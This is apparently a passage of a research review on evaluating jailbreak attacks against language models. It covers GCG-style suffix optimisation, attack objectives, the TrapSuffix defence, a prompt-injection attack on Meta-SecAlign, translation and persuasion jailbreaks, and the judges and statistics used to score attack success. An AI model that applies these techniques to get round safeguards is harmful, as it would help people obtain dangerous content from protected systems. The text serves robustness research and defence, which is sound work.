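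Expected reward is consistent in theory, but Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that their practical version isn't strictly consistent. It uses only a few answers, some of which are not random samples, and it compares each reward with an average that changes from step to step. AdvPrefix isn't consistent either, because it still scores prompts by the probability of an opening. So an attack with a better objective can show that a model is less robust than it seemed, but if the attack fails, that can't show that the model is safe.

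Training against the usual target can create a false impression of robustness. The probability of a harmful answer is a sum over all possible openings:

P(harm) = sum of P(opening) × P(harm | opening) over all openings

If developers train a model never to begin with "Sure, here is", or to refuse even after beginning that way, they reduce one term of this sum. An attack that targets only this opening will then fail, even if the model would still give harmful answers after other openings. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on this opening because so many attacks target it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this has already happened, and see the success of their new openings as evidence that safety training doesn't generalise to openings it didn't cover. They suggest training on these openings too, but the same problem could then arise with openings that nobody has tried.

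On the recovery-trained Llama 2, the number of answers made a much larger difference than the choice of objective. With 50 answers, the usual target reached a success rate of 52 per cent, against 55 per cent for the entropy objective. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the entropy objective works on this model because the model learned to recover only from a particular class of harmful openings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual target did almost as well.

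Developers who report low attack success should therefore test several objectives, including at least one adapted to their defence. The highest success rate they find is only a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve.

### Snare: reshaping the loss to mislead the search

A defence can also exploit the weakness of the usual loss. Snare, which appeared in February 2026 and was first called TrapSuffix, changes a model so that attackers who minimise the target-token loss are drawn towards suffixes that don't work. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune the model around 100 "trap" tokens that are rare in ordinary text. The training has four aims:

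- A suffix with a trap token should have a lower target-token loss than a random suffix without one, by a margin of 0.42. This makes the target string about 1.5 times as likely.
- The loss should nevertheless stay high enough that a trap suffix rarely leads to a harmful answer.
- The gradient should make trap tokens look like the best replacements, so that a search like GCG's tries them.
- After a trap suffix, the model should prefer a harmless answer without refusal phrases to a harmful one. An attack that stops when refusal phrases disappear will then stop too early.

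The last of these worked almost perfectly against the template-based AutoDAN, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no refusal phrases. Every answer that AutoDAN accepted was harmless on two of the three defended models, and 96 per cent were harmless on the third.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, using 100 JailbreakBench requests. GPT-4o judged the answers. The attacks' average success rate fell from 53 per cent without a defence to about 1 per cent with the Snare defence. In the abstract, Du and colleagues give the lower figure as "below 0.01%", apparently because they treated a rate of 0.01 as a percentage.

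The 1 per cent figure leaves out most of the harmful answers. Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure even when the model gives a harmful answer if the suffix contains a trap token, because the defender can then trace the attack. Of the 1,500 combinations of request, attack and model, 124 (about 8 per cent) produced a harmful answer, which is still far below 53 per cent. Of those 124 answers, 109 were traceable, but tracing an attack doesn't prevent the harm unless the defender also blocks the answer.

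Du and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. With Qwen-2.5-7B, they let the attacker know some or all of the trap tokens and avoid them. GCG didn't succeed on any of 25 requests. With so few requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. They also gave an attacker who knew all the trap tokens up to 4,000 search steps.

All these adaptive tests used GCG, whose usual loss Snare is trained to distort. An attack that rewards harmful answers, or maximises the entropy of the first token, would use different information to choose its prompts, so the GCG results can't show whether Snare would stop it.

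## When is the loss itself the right measure?

Some attackers want the model to produce one exact string, so nobody has to judge whether the output is harmful. The target-token loss measures the right event in these cases, although a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the string.

### A command that has to match exactly

Suppose a garden centre lets a language model control its sprinklers. The model reads messages from staff and visitors, and a program turns on the water only if the model's whole answer is "WATER ON". A prankster sends a message with an adversarial suffix, hoping to soak the other visitors.

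The target's three tokens are "WATER", "ON" and the marker that ends the answer. The marker is included because the program would ignore a longer answer such as "WATER ON is for staff only". If the model samples its answer, the target's probability is exactly the prankster's chance of success on each attempt, so the loss is a consistent objective.

With greedy decoding, it isn't. The table compares two prompts, using invented probabilities.

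| | Prompt E | Prompt F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "WATER" | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "ON", after "WATER" | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Probability that the answer then ends | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Summed loss | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| Success with sampling | 43% | 29% |

E has the lower loss and works more often with sampling. But if the most likely first word after E is "NO", with a probability of 0.50, greedy decoding never produces the command after E and always produces it after F.

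An attacker who wants the model to output an exact string can check whether it will without generating an answer. Greedy decoding produces the string only if each of its tokens is the most likely choice after the ones before it. The forward pass that computes the loss also shows whether this is so, so the check takes almost no extra compute.

A suffix can also change before it reaches the model. The search works with tokens, but the attacker enters text, which the tokeniser may split into different tokens. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a GCG search for prompts that recover a model's original facts after someone has edited them. The search avoids this problem by allowing only token sequences that stay the same when converted to text and tokenised again.

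### Exact strings in published attacks

In 2023 Zou and colleagues tested GCG on exact strings as well as on harmful requests. They wrote 500 offensive or dangerous strings, averaging 16 tokens, and counted an attack as a success only if the model output the string exactly. The search could choose the entire user prompt. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier search method that picks one position at each step and tries replacements only there. Success rates are percentages of 100 strings or 100 requests.

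| Model | Method | Exact strings: loss | Exact strings: success | Harmful requests: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 25 | 95 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 0.1 | 88 | 99 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 0.9 | 3 | 45 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 0.3 | 57 | 56 |

Of AutoPrompt and GCG, the method with the lower loss produced far more of the exact strings on each model. Two other methods, with losses between 2.3 and 5.0, produced none. AutoPrompt and GCG differed much less on harmful requests, especially on Vicuna, where even the weaker method nearly always succeeded. Exact strings are therefore a more sensitive test of the search algorithm, but producing many more of them may increase harmful answers only slightly.

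A classifier's verdict can also be the target. *Claudini* describes attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. The target string is the model's whole output: an empty reasoning section, the verdict "0" for a harmless message, and the end marker. The attacker fixes the reasoning as empty to avoid averaging over every reasoning text the model might write.

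The researchers tested the attacks with greedy decoding on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first three methods in the table are earlier ones. AI coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6 developed the other two using a single request outside those 40.

| Method | Success on the 40 test requests | Loss on the test requests | Loss on the development request |
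|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |
| Agent-designed, first run | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Agent-designed, second run | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Ranking the five methods by their loss on the test requests gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. But TAO, which had the lowest loss on the development request, had the lowest success rate. So even when the target is the whole goal, a low loss on one request may not carry over to others.

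The 80 per cent is the share of dangerous requests that the filter let through, not the share that produced harmful answers. An attacker would also need the model behind the filter to answer the requests, and the experiment didn't include such a model.

The third example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat only as data, such as an email. The researchers attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to ignore such instructions, and tried to make it output "Hacked" instead of doing the user's harmless task. The best agent-designed algorithm succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier method after automated tuning. The researchers entered the suffixes directly as tokens, and some might split into different tokens if an attacker sent them as text.

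### Ranking search algorithms on random strings

The agents in *Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026, started from a library of 33 earlier attack methods. To compare these purely as search algorithms, the researchers removed most parts designed for jailbreaking, including penalties for refusal phrases, extra weight on the first token and rewards from judges. They kept a few that they considered central to a method, such as AttnGCG's extra term to direct the model's attention to the suffix.

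Each method had the same computing budget to find a 15-token suffix that, with no other text in the prompt, made a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that a method could exploit. The task is also known to be possible when the suffix is longer than the target, since the suffix can, for instance, include an instruction to repeat the target.

The best earlier method, a version of I-GCG, averaged a loss of 3.23 over five models. GCG came eighth with 4.43, and the best agent-designed algorithms reached 1.85. These must be averages per token, because guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5 per token and 115 for the whole target. A loss of 4.43 then means a typical probability of about 1 per cent per token, and 1.85 means about 16 per cent. Within this budget, most methods were usually far from producing the string, so the ranking mainly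 shows which ones came closest.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. ADC, which adjusts the suffix as continuous numbers, reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B but only 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B. One of the two agent-designed algorithms with the best average had a slightly higher loss than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B (4.49 against 4.15).

We can infer little from a low rank about how well the original attack produces harmful answers. The REINFORCE version of GCG came third from the bottom, although Geisler and colleagues had doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 with it. Its strength was the judge, which the researchers who ranked the methods replaced with a count of matching target tokens. Random samples from a model hardly ever match a random string, so this version probably had almost nothing to learn from. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search also ranked low without its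 handwritten template. The researchers who did the ranking caution that a method near the bottom isn't necessarily weak.

A very low loss can be misleading too. The suffix was long enough to contain the target, so an agent running GPT-5.5 started its search from a suffix that included it. This method reached a loss of 0.04 on new random strings, compared with 0.26 for the best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6, but it did worse than the best tuned earlier method on the prompt-injection task. The agent had found a shortcut for forcing random strings rather than a better search algorithm, and the researchers left the method out of their main comparison.

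*Claudini* doesn't test whether the algorithms that rank highest also produce more harmful answers. The attacks on the filter and on Meta-SecAlign show that lower losses can carry over to new models and targets, but in both cases success means getting the model to produce a fixed output.

### From the ranking to harmful answers

A second comparison does test this link. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, ran 14 search algorithms on four open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-26B. Each algorithm attacked 15 harmful requests three times per model, with the same computing budget and the usual kind of target, a compliant opening to the answer. They ranked the algorithms once by loss and once by how harmful StrongREJECT rated the answers. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

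This correlation is good evidence that a better search for the same target leads to more harmful answers on average. It doesn't justify picking the single suffix with the lowest loss, because each algorithm's position is an average over many runs. The correlation may also depend heavily on the weakest algorithms. HotFlip, the oldest of the 14, was far behind all the others, and it is easy to rank very weak methods below very strong ones.

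The result indirectly supports the ranking on random strings, because the two partly agree. In both, GCG did worse than MAC, a version of GCG that smooths the gradient over several steps, but much better than GBDA, PEZ and BEAST.

But all 14 algorithms used the same kind of target, so their ranking can't show whether that target was a good one. Ben-Tov and Sharif examined this separately on Gemma-3-12B. They kept MAC as the search algorithm, changed one other part of the attack at a time, and tested each suffix on 100 new requests. Replacing the usual target with an answer from a jailbroken version of the same model raised the median StrongREJECT score by more than half. They conclude that the usual target is a bottleneck. The attack with a handwritten template scored highest, mostly because of the template rather than the optimised suffix.

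### The argument for simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that researchers should make more use of goals they can measure directly. Their main complaint is that judged harm mixes the question of whether an attack can change a model's behaviour with the question of what the model ought to refuse.

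Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trains its models to avoid this. A model might copy the text without any attack, and the benchmark would still record a lack of robustness. People and judges also disagree about what is harmful. If the judge is a company's model, an update to that model can change an attack's score even when the attack stays the same.

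Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem up. Researchers could study one narrow kind of harm that software can detect reliably, such as the use of slurs. They could also score attacks by how well they achieve a fixed objective, without judging any answers. In one proposed test, developers train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and the attacker has to make it reveal the key. A failed attack must then be due to the search, because a working trigger is known to exist, whereas an attack on an ordinary model may fail because there is no jailbreak to find.

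The proposal depends on the assumption that attacks on language models are weak mainly because their search algorithms are weak. Later results only partly support this. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that better algorithms produce more harm, but that the usual target limits them. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target, which is what a perfect search would achieve, most answers were still harmless.

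This affects the choice of simple objective. Another proposed objective is to make a compliant answer to a harmful request more likely. If the target is a fixed opening, this is the usual target-token loss, with all the problems described in the earlier sections. Using a secret key as the target avoids these problems because revealing the key is the entire outcome being measured.

A number can be easy to reproduce and still measure the wrong thing. Anyone could reproduce the GPT-5.5 agent's loss of 0.04, for example, without learning which attack is stronger. Schwinn and colleagues themselves warn that progress on simplified tasks could create a false sense of security. Image classifiers that resisted small, precisely defined changes to an image sometimes failed when someone changed its colours. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading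 language models of 2024, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Real products also have filters and monitoring that a test of a single model leaves out.

Schwinn and colleagues present simpler tasks as an addition to comprehensive assessment, which they accept is still important. The experiments above support using both. A fixed string works well for comparing search algorithms, but claims about a model's safety need evidence about its answers.

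### A test for any target string

To decide whether the loss is enough, ask whether the target string could appear in full without anything bad having happened.

In the sprinkler example, the target output is enough to cause the harm, because the visitors get wet once the model has written "WATER ON" and stopped. The same is true of the secret key. For the safety filter, whether the output is enough depends on what the evaluator is testing. A verdict of "0" on a dangerous request is a failure of the filter, but no harm follows if the model behind it refuses. The word "Hacked" is harmless, but if it appears, an outsider's text has overridden the user's instructions. The same attack might still fail to make the model send a password.

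An answer that begins with "Sure, here is" and repeats the full request can still turn out to be a refusal, a joke or unrelated advice. When that is possible, the loss can't be the final measure, and someone has to read the rest of the answer.

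## How should a single answer be judged?

When the target string isn't itself harmful, a judge has to read the rest of the answer. Judges make mistakes, but they also disagree because "harmful" can mean that the answer breaks the developer's policy, that it would help a wrongdoer, or that its dangerous content is factually correct.

Suppose a user again asks how to sneak into a cinema without paying, and the developer's policy forbids helping. If the model encourages the user but suggests no way in, it may have broken the policy, but the answer is useless. If it advises the user to claim a legal right to free entry that doesn't exist, the answer is specific and on topic, but wrong. If it only lists when the films end, it probably breaks no policy, but the list is correct and would help someone planning to slip in through the exit.

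A developer testing its safety training mainly needs to know whether answers breach policy, while someone estimating the danger to the public also needs to know whether they are useful and correct. These judgements depend on more than the answer itself. For example, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark request about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses without any attack. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that usefulness depends on what the user could have found anyway, for instance with a web search.

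### Judges that look for particular words

The crudest method is to check whether the answer begins with the target string. Like the target-token loss, this check wrongly favours answers that begin with the target string but turn out harmless, and it misses harmful answers that begin differently. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target string, every answer would have passed this check, but most were harmless.

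A more common judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Tan and colleagues call this a prefix-based judgment, although it doesn't check for the target string. It wrongly counts empty agreements, unrelated answers and gibberish as successes, and it misses harmful answers that contain a listed phrase, for example in a disclaimer.

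On AdvBench requests, Tan and colleagues' GCG attack succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-0.5B by this measure, compared with 62.6 per cent when GPT-4o judged the answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7 and 39.9 per cent. All are averages over ten runs. The study has no human labels, so the gaps measure how much the two judges disagree, not how often either is wrong.

The gap can be much larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the four answers back into English. When judged by refusal phrases, at least one of the four answers succeeded in 144 of the 150 combinations of request and model (96.0 per cent). A Qwen3-30B judge using the StrongREJECT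 rubric, described below, counted only 4 of the 150 as successes (2.7 per cent). The attack ranked first of the eight by refusal phrases and last by the rubric.

To see why, the researchers read one Vicuna answer for each request. Of the 50 answers, 31 translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated it as a translation task. These answers contained no refusal phrase, but they did not help with the request either. Souly and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they tried to reproduce a claim that translation into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 on 43 per cent of requests. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

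In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GCG's success rate also depended heavily on how answers were judged. On Vicuna, the rate was 90 per cent when checking for refusal phrases and 34 per cent when using the rubric. On Llama 2, the rates were 34 and 18 per cent respectively.

The same data suggest that searching for refusal phrases can miss harmful answers too. One attack uses persuasion techniques to reword the request in five ways. On Vicuna, the refusal-phrase check counted a success for 46 of the 50 requests and the rubric for all 50. For the other four requests, every answer must have contained a listed phrase, although the rubric judge considered at least one of them harmful. (This assumes that both judges saw the same answers, as the paper states.)

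### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise harmful text. Moderation classifiers, which websites use to filter content, generally check for toxic language rather than whether the answer helps with the request, so they can wrongly count a merely offensive answer as a successful attack. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's moderation service flagged an answer in which the model swore, gleefully agreed to the request and then only repeated it in fragments.

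Moderation classifiers also miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language. When people saw at least some harm in an answer, the moderation service's verdict differed from the human score by an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other classifiers are built to judge jailbreaks. The HarmBench judge, a version of Llama 2 13B, reads both the request and the answer, so it can detect when an answer is off topic. But Zhu and colleagues found that it labelled both a one-sentence agreement and the answer that treated planting a bomb as gardening as unsafe. They suggest that developers built such judges around the answers of older models, which were mostly plain refusals or clearly harmful.

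A classifier can overcount successes for one attack and undercount them for another. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It counted 40 of the 50 Vicuna answers from the translation attack as successes. Since 31 of the 50 only translated the request, at least 21 of those 40 verdicts were wrong. On DeepInception, an attack that puts the request inside nested science fiction stories, the same classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while the rubric judge counted 56. The classifier may have missed harmful instructions told as a story, or the rubric judge may have accepted harmless stories. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so we can't tell which.

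### Language models with a written rubric

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge if it receives the request, the answer and written scoring instructions. The JailbreakBench judge gives a single verdict this way. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in February 2024, instead splits the decision into three parts. The model first decides whether the answer refuses the request, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5.

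A refusal scores zero. Otherwise, software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. With s for specificity and c for convincingness, this gives

score = ½ × [(s − 1)/4 + (c − 1)/4] = (s + c − 2) / 8

The table applies the formula to three answers to the cinema request. The ratings are invented.

| Answer | Refusal? | Specificity | Convincingness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Yes | any | any | 0 |
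| "Sure, here is how to sneak into a cinema without paying." (ends there) | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A plan that says which door to use, when, and what to tell the usher | No | 5 | 4 | 0.875 |

Subtracting 2 matters because the lowest rating is 1. Without it, the empty agreement would score 0.25.

To count successes, researchers need a cut-off score, often 0.5. A high rating can offset a low one, so an answer rated 5 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.625 and passes. An evaluator who cares whether the instructions would work may not want to count it as a success.

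Souly and colleagues released two versions of their grader. The first gives the rubric to any capable language model, and their paper uses GPT-4o-mini. The second is a classifier that imitates the rubric. It is a small Gemma model trained on about 15,000 answers, with the first version's scores as labels.

Zhu and colleagues tested the small model on the two answers that the HarmBench judge got wrong. The model scored the empty agreement 0.13, close to the correct score of zero, but it scored the gardening joke 0.93, perhaps because the joke is full of specific, confidently worded steps. The rubric can also give too low a score to an answer that refuses first and then complies. If the judge marks the answer as a refusal, it scores zero, however much harmful detail follows.

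Zhu and colleagues' own judge, the Llama-3.1-70B model described earlier, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They prefilled the start of its output because a safety-trained model may refuse to assess harmful text.

JADES, a more recent judge, breaks the request into sub-questions and gives each a weight. It finds the sentences in the response that address each sub-question, scores them on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. A response that agrees to help but gives no content answers none of the sub-questions, and neither does a fluent answer about something else.

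The choice of language model as judge matters as well as the rubric. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the general quality of answers out of 10. Inserting errors into the reasoning lowered the average rating by 4.5 points with Qwen3-8B but only 1.1 with Llama 2 7B. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, which was supposed to leave the information unchanged, lowered it by 0.4 to 2.0 points. A judge of harm could be swayed in similar ways, although the experiment tested only ratings of quality.

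### People, and how well other judges match them

Researchers usually test automatic judges against human verdicts, which they treat as correct. People can recognise a joke or a translated request more easily than most software. But without expert knowledge, they may accept plausible instructions that wouldn't work, or miss the importance of a dry technical detail. They also disagree about borderline cases, and reading thousands of harmful answers is slow and unpleasant.

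Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 answers from four models, and scored each answer by the median of its five ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then compared these scores with those from nine automatic judges. The table shows six of the judges. The last column compares how each judge and the human labellers ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Judge | Average over- or underestimate | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people |
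|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier rubric | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o-mini with rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The judge based on refusal phrases had a negative correlation, meaning that it tended to rank less effective attacks higher. The best judges were accurate partly because completely harmless answers are easy to score. On answers in which people saw some harm, even the StrongREJECT rubric was off by an average of 0.20. Souly and colleagues were also testing their own judge. They took their attacks from social media and earlier papers on handwritten prompts and translation, so the results may not apply to GCG.

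Zhu and colleagues' 800 hand-labelled answers all came from GCG attacks. The table shows the percentage of these answers on which each judge agreed with the human label. StrongREJECT here refers to the small trained model.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5 | 84.5 | 92.5 | 76.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
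| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 86.0 |

The existing judges' false positives were incomplete or unfaithful answers, never direct refusals. This is why they did worst on Gemma-2, which rarely refuses outright. Zhu and colleagues report that existing judges put the success rate on Gemma-2 at nearly 40 per cent, when the true rate was about 10 per cent. The agreement rates suggest a slightly smaller exaggeration, because a judge that gets 24 per cent of answers wrong can raise a rate of 10 per cent to at most 34 per cent.

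Agreement rates can also make a judge look better than it is. If only 10 per cent of Gemma-2's answers were harmful, a judge that called every answer harmless would agree with people 90 per cent of the time, more often than any judge in the table. The comparison may also overstate how well two of the judges perform. Zhu and colleagues chose the StrongREJECT cut-off of 0.6 because it worked best on these answers, and they designed their own judge to correct the errors they had seen in the others.

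Judges usually run on different language models, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from the method or the model. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of answers. Five ran on the same uncensored Qwen model, while HarmBench kept its own classifier. The JailbreakQR set has 400 answers, including refusals and answers to GCG prompts. The JailMeter-Eva set has 330 answers and no refusals, and people labelled 73 of the answers as successful jailbreaks.

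JADES agreed with people most often on both sets. On JailbreakQR, it agreed with them on 92.3 per cent of answers, followed by StrongREJECT with 89.5 per cent and HarmBench with 88.3 per cent. JADES wrongly judged 5.8 per cent of the harmless answers to be harmful. On JailMeter-Eva, JADES agreed with people on 95.2 per cent of answers, StrongREJECT on 93.0 per cent and JailbreakBench on 85.5 per cent. Calling every answer in that set harmless would have matched people's judgements 77.9 per cent of the time.

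JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same researchers, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success. But JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which came from the developers of a competing judge. Mu suggests that judges do better when they break the decision into parts instead of giving one overall verdict. HarmBench, which gives only a yes or no, also did well, so training a classifier for the task can make up for a lack of structure. All the answers were in English and came from models dating from 2023 and 2024.

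### Is the harmful answer correct?

An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with BabyBLUE, a benchmark that examines apparent jailbreaks whose content is unreliable because the model made it up. To recognise made-up content in an answer to a dangerous request, however, a judge has to know what a correct answer would be.

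Nikolić and colleagues avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics questions and multiple-choice biology questions, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. In some experiments, they made the model refuse through a system prompt instruction or extra training. In others, they reworded the mathematics so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse, for example by asking it to add up bombs instead of numbers. They also wrote a version about unicorns and kept a bomb question only if the model could solve the unicorn version, which made it less likely that strange wording alone caused the errors.

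They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

"Before" refers to the original model, which doesn't refuse these questions. "After" covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. If the original model solves 90 per cent of the problems and the jailbroken one gets 45 per cent of its answers right, the tax is 50 per cent.

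Attacks with similar success at preventing refusals reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. On school mathematics problems, PAIR's rewritten prompts reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by up to 91 per cent. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model complying, reduced it very little. The model could therefore still do the mathematics after being trained to refuse it, so the loss must come from the attack prompts. These results show how much an attack reduces the model's ability, but not whether its instructions for a real crime would work.

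Souly and colleagues had found a similar pattern with 37 jailbreaks. They tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that its willingness to answer wouldn't affect the results. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 ordinary exam questions.

PAIR was among the most effective attacks in Souly and colleagues' tests, but it had one of the highest taxes in Nikolić and colleagues' experiments. The difference in tasks may fully explain this. However, the StrongREJECT score doesn't measure correctness, so some of PAIR's answers to harmful requests may also have been convincing but wrong.

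### Choosing and checking a judge

Evaluators should define success before they run the attack. They should state whether they are looking for policy breaches, useful help or correct instructions, and how they will treat borderline cases such as partial answers, fiction and harmful text in a model's reasoning. These choices affect the results. Mu counted partially successful answers in JailbreakQR as jailbreaks, while Zhu and colleagues counted incomplete answers as failures.

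The next step is to test the judge on answers from the attack and model under study. In *Position*, a paper on the reliability of safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) compared the HarmBench judge with the small StrongREJECT model on 5,269,564 answers from 10 attacks and 25 models. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, but the gap varied, reaching 25 per cent for some attacks and 24 per cent for some models. At least one judge must therefore be more accurate for some attacks and models than for others.

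This can change which model looks safer. In the same paper, Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, o1 resisted about 87.5 per cent of the attacks and Claude about 78.9 per cent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the rates were 92 per cent for o1 and 90 per cent for Claude, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.38). The automatic judge had wrongly marked more of Claude's answers as harmful than o1's.

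Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This can reveal a badly biased judge but gives only a rough error rate. If the judge is wrong about 10 of 100 randomly chosen answers, its true error rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per cent. If attacks rarely succeed, a random sample will also contain too few harmful answers to estimate how many the judge misses. It is better to draw some answers from those the judge accepted and some from those it rejected, and to hide the judge's verdicts from the people labelling the answers.

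The judge that scores the final answers should be different from any judge that guided the attack, since the attack may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used Qwen3-30B in both roles for some attacks and didn't validate it as a judge in their setting.

Finally, evaluators should publish the judge's exact version, instructions and cut-off, along with separate counts of the harmless answers it accepted and the harmful ones it missed. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two kinds of error. For example, the published scores for JailbreakBench's judge on JailMeter-Eva imply that it accepted about 85 answers, of which about 30 were harmless, and missed about 18 of the 73 harmful ones. Because many of these errors cancelled out, its total of 85 was fairly close to the true 73.

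## How should successes be counted into a rate?

An attack success rate combines many verdicts on single answers into one percentage. It describes the whole evaluation procedure, including which requests the evaluators used, how many prompts they tried for each, how many answers they sampled, when they stopped and which judge they chose. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same, yet people often quote the rate as if it described a model or an attack.

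### What the percentage counts

Suppose an attacker has three suffixes and three requests, and each suffix jailbreaks a different request. The average success rate of the suffixes and the success rate of the best single suffix are both 33 per cent. But if the attacker may try all three suffixes on each request, the ASR is 100 per cent, because each request has a suffix that works on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single prompt, while others use it for the share of requests on which at least one prompt succeeds.

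Published attacks also differ widely in the number of attempts they make, which Beyer and colleagues compared in their July 2025 paper on sampling. GCG normally gets one answer, after 500 search steps. PAIR gets one answer to each of up to 90 prompts. Best-of-N, a 2024 attack that randomly scrambles letters and changes capitals in the request, gets one answer to each of up to 10,000 prompts and counts as successful if any one of them works.

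The stopping rule also affects the success rate. Many attacks stop as soon as a judge accepts an answer, which saves computation. But if the judge wrongly accepts a harmless answer, the attack never reaches the harmful one it might have found later. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the judge that stops the attack therefore affects which answers a second judge evaluates.

### How small chances add up

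If each attempt on a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1 per cent, the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 400 | 98% |

The formula fits repeated sampling from one fixed prompt, because the software draws each answer separately from the same probabilities. It doesn't fit an attack like PAIR, which writes each new prompt in response to earlier answers.

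The formula also applies to one request at a time. Beyer and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B to unaltered HarmBench requests. With one answer per request, the success rate was 12 per cent. If each answer had a 12 per cent chance of success whatever the request, ten answers would succeed on 72 per cent of requests and 100 answers on nearly all of them. The measured rates were 31 per cent with ten answers, 56 per cent with 100 and 71 per cent with 1,000.

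The gap arises because requests differ in their chance of success. If one request has a 24 per cent chance on each attempt and another has none, the average is 12 per cent, but repeated sampling can only ever jailbreak the first. Whenever requests differ in this way, putting the average chance into the formula overestimates the rate for K attempts, so evaluators have to measure that rate directly.

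The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a higher temperature, the model picks unlikely tokens more often. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 49 combinations of sampling settings on two Llama 2 chat models, with 100 requests and 49 answers per request for each combination. The one-answer success rate stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

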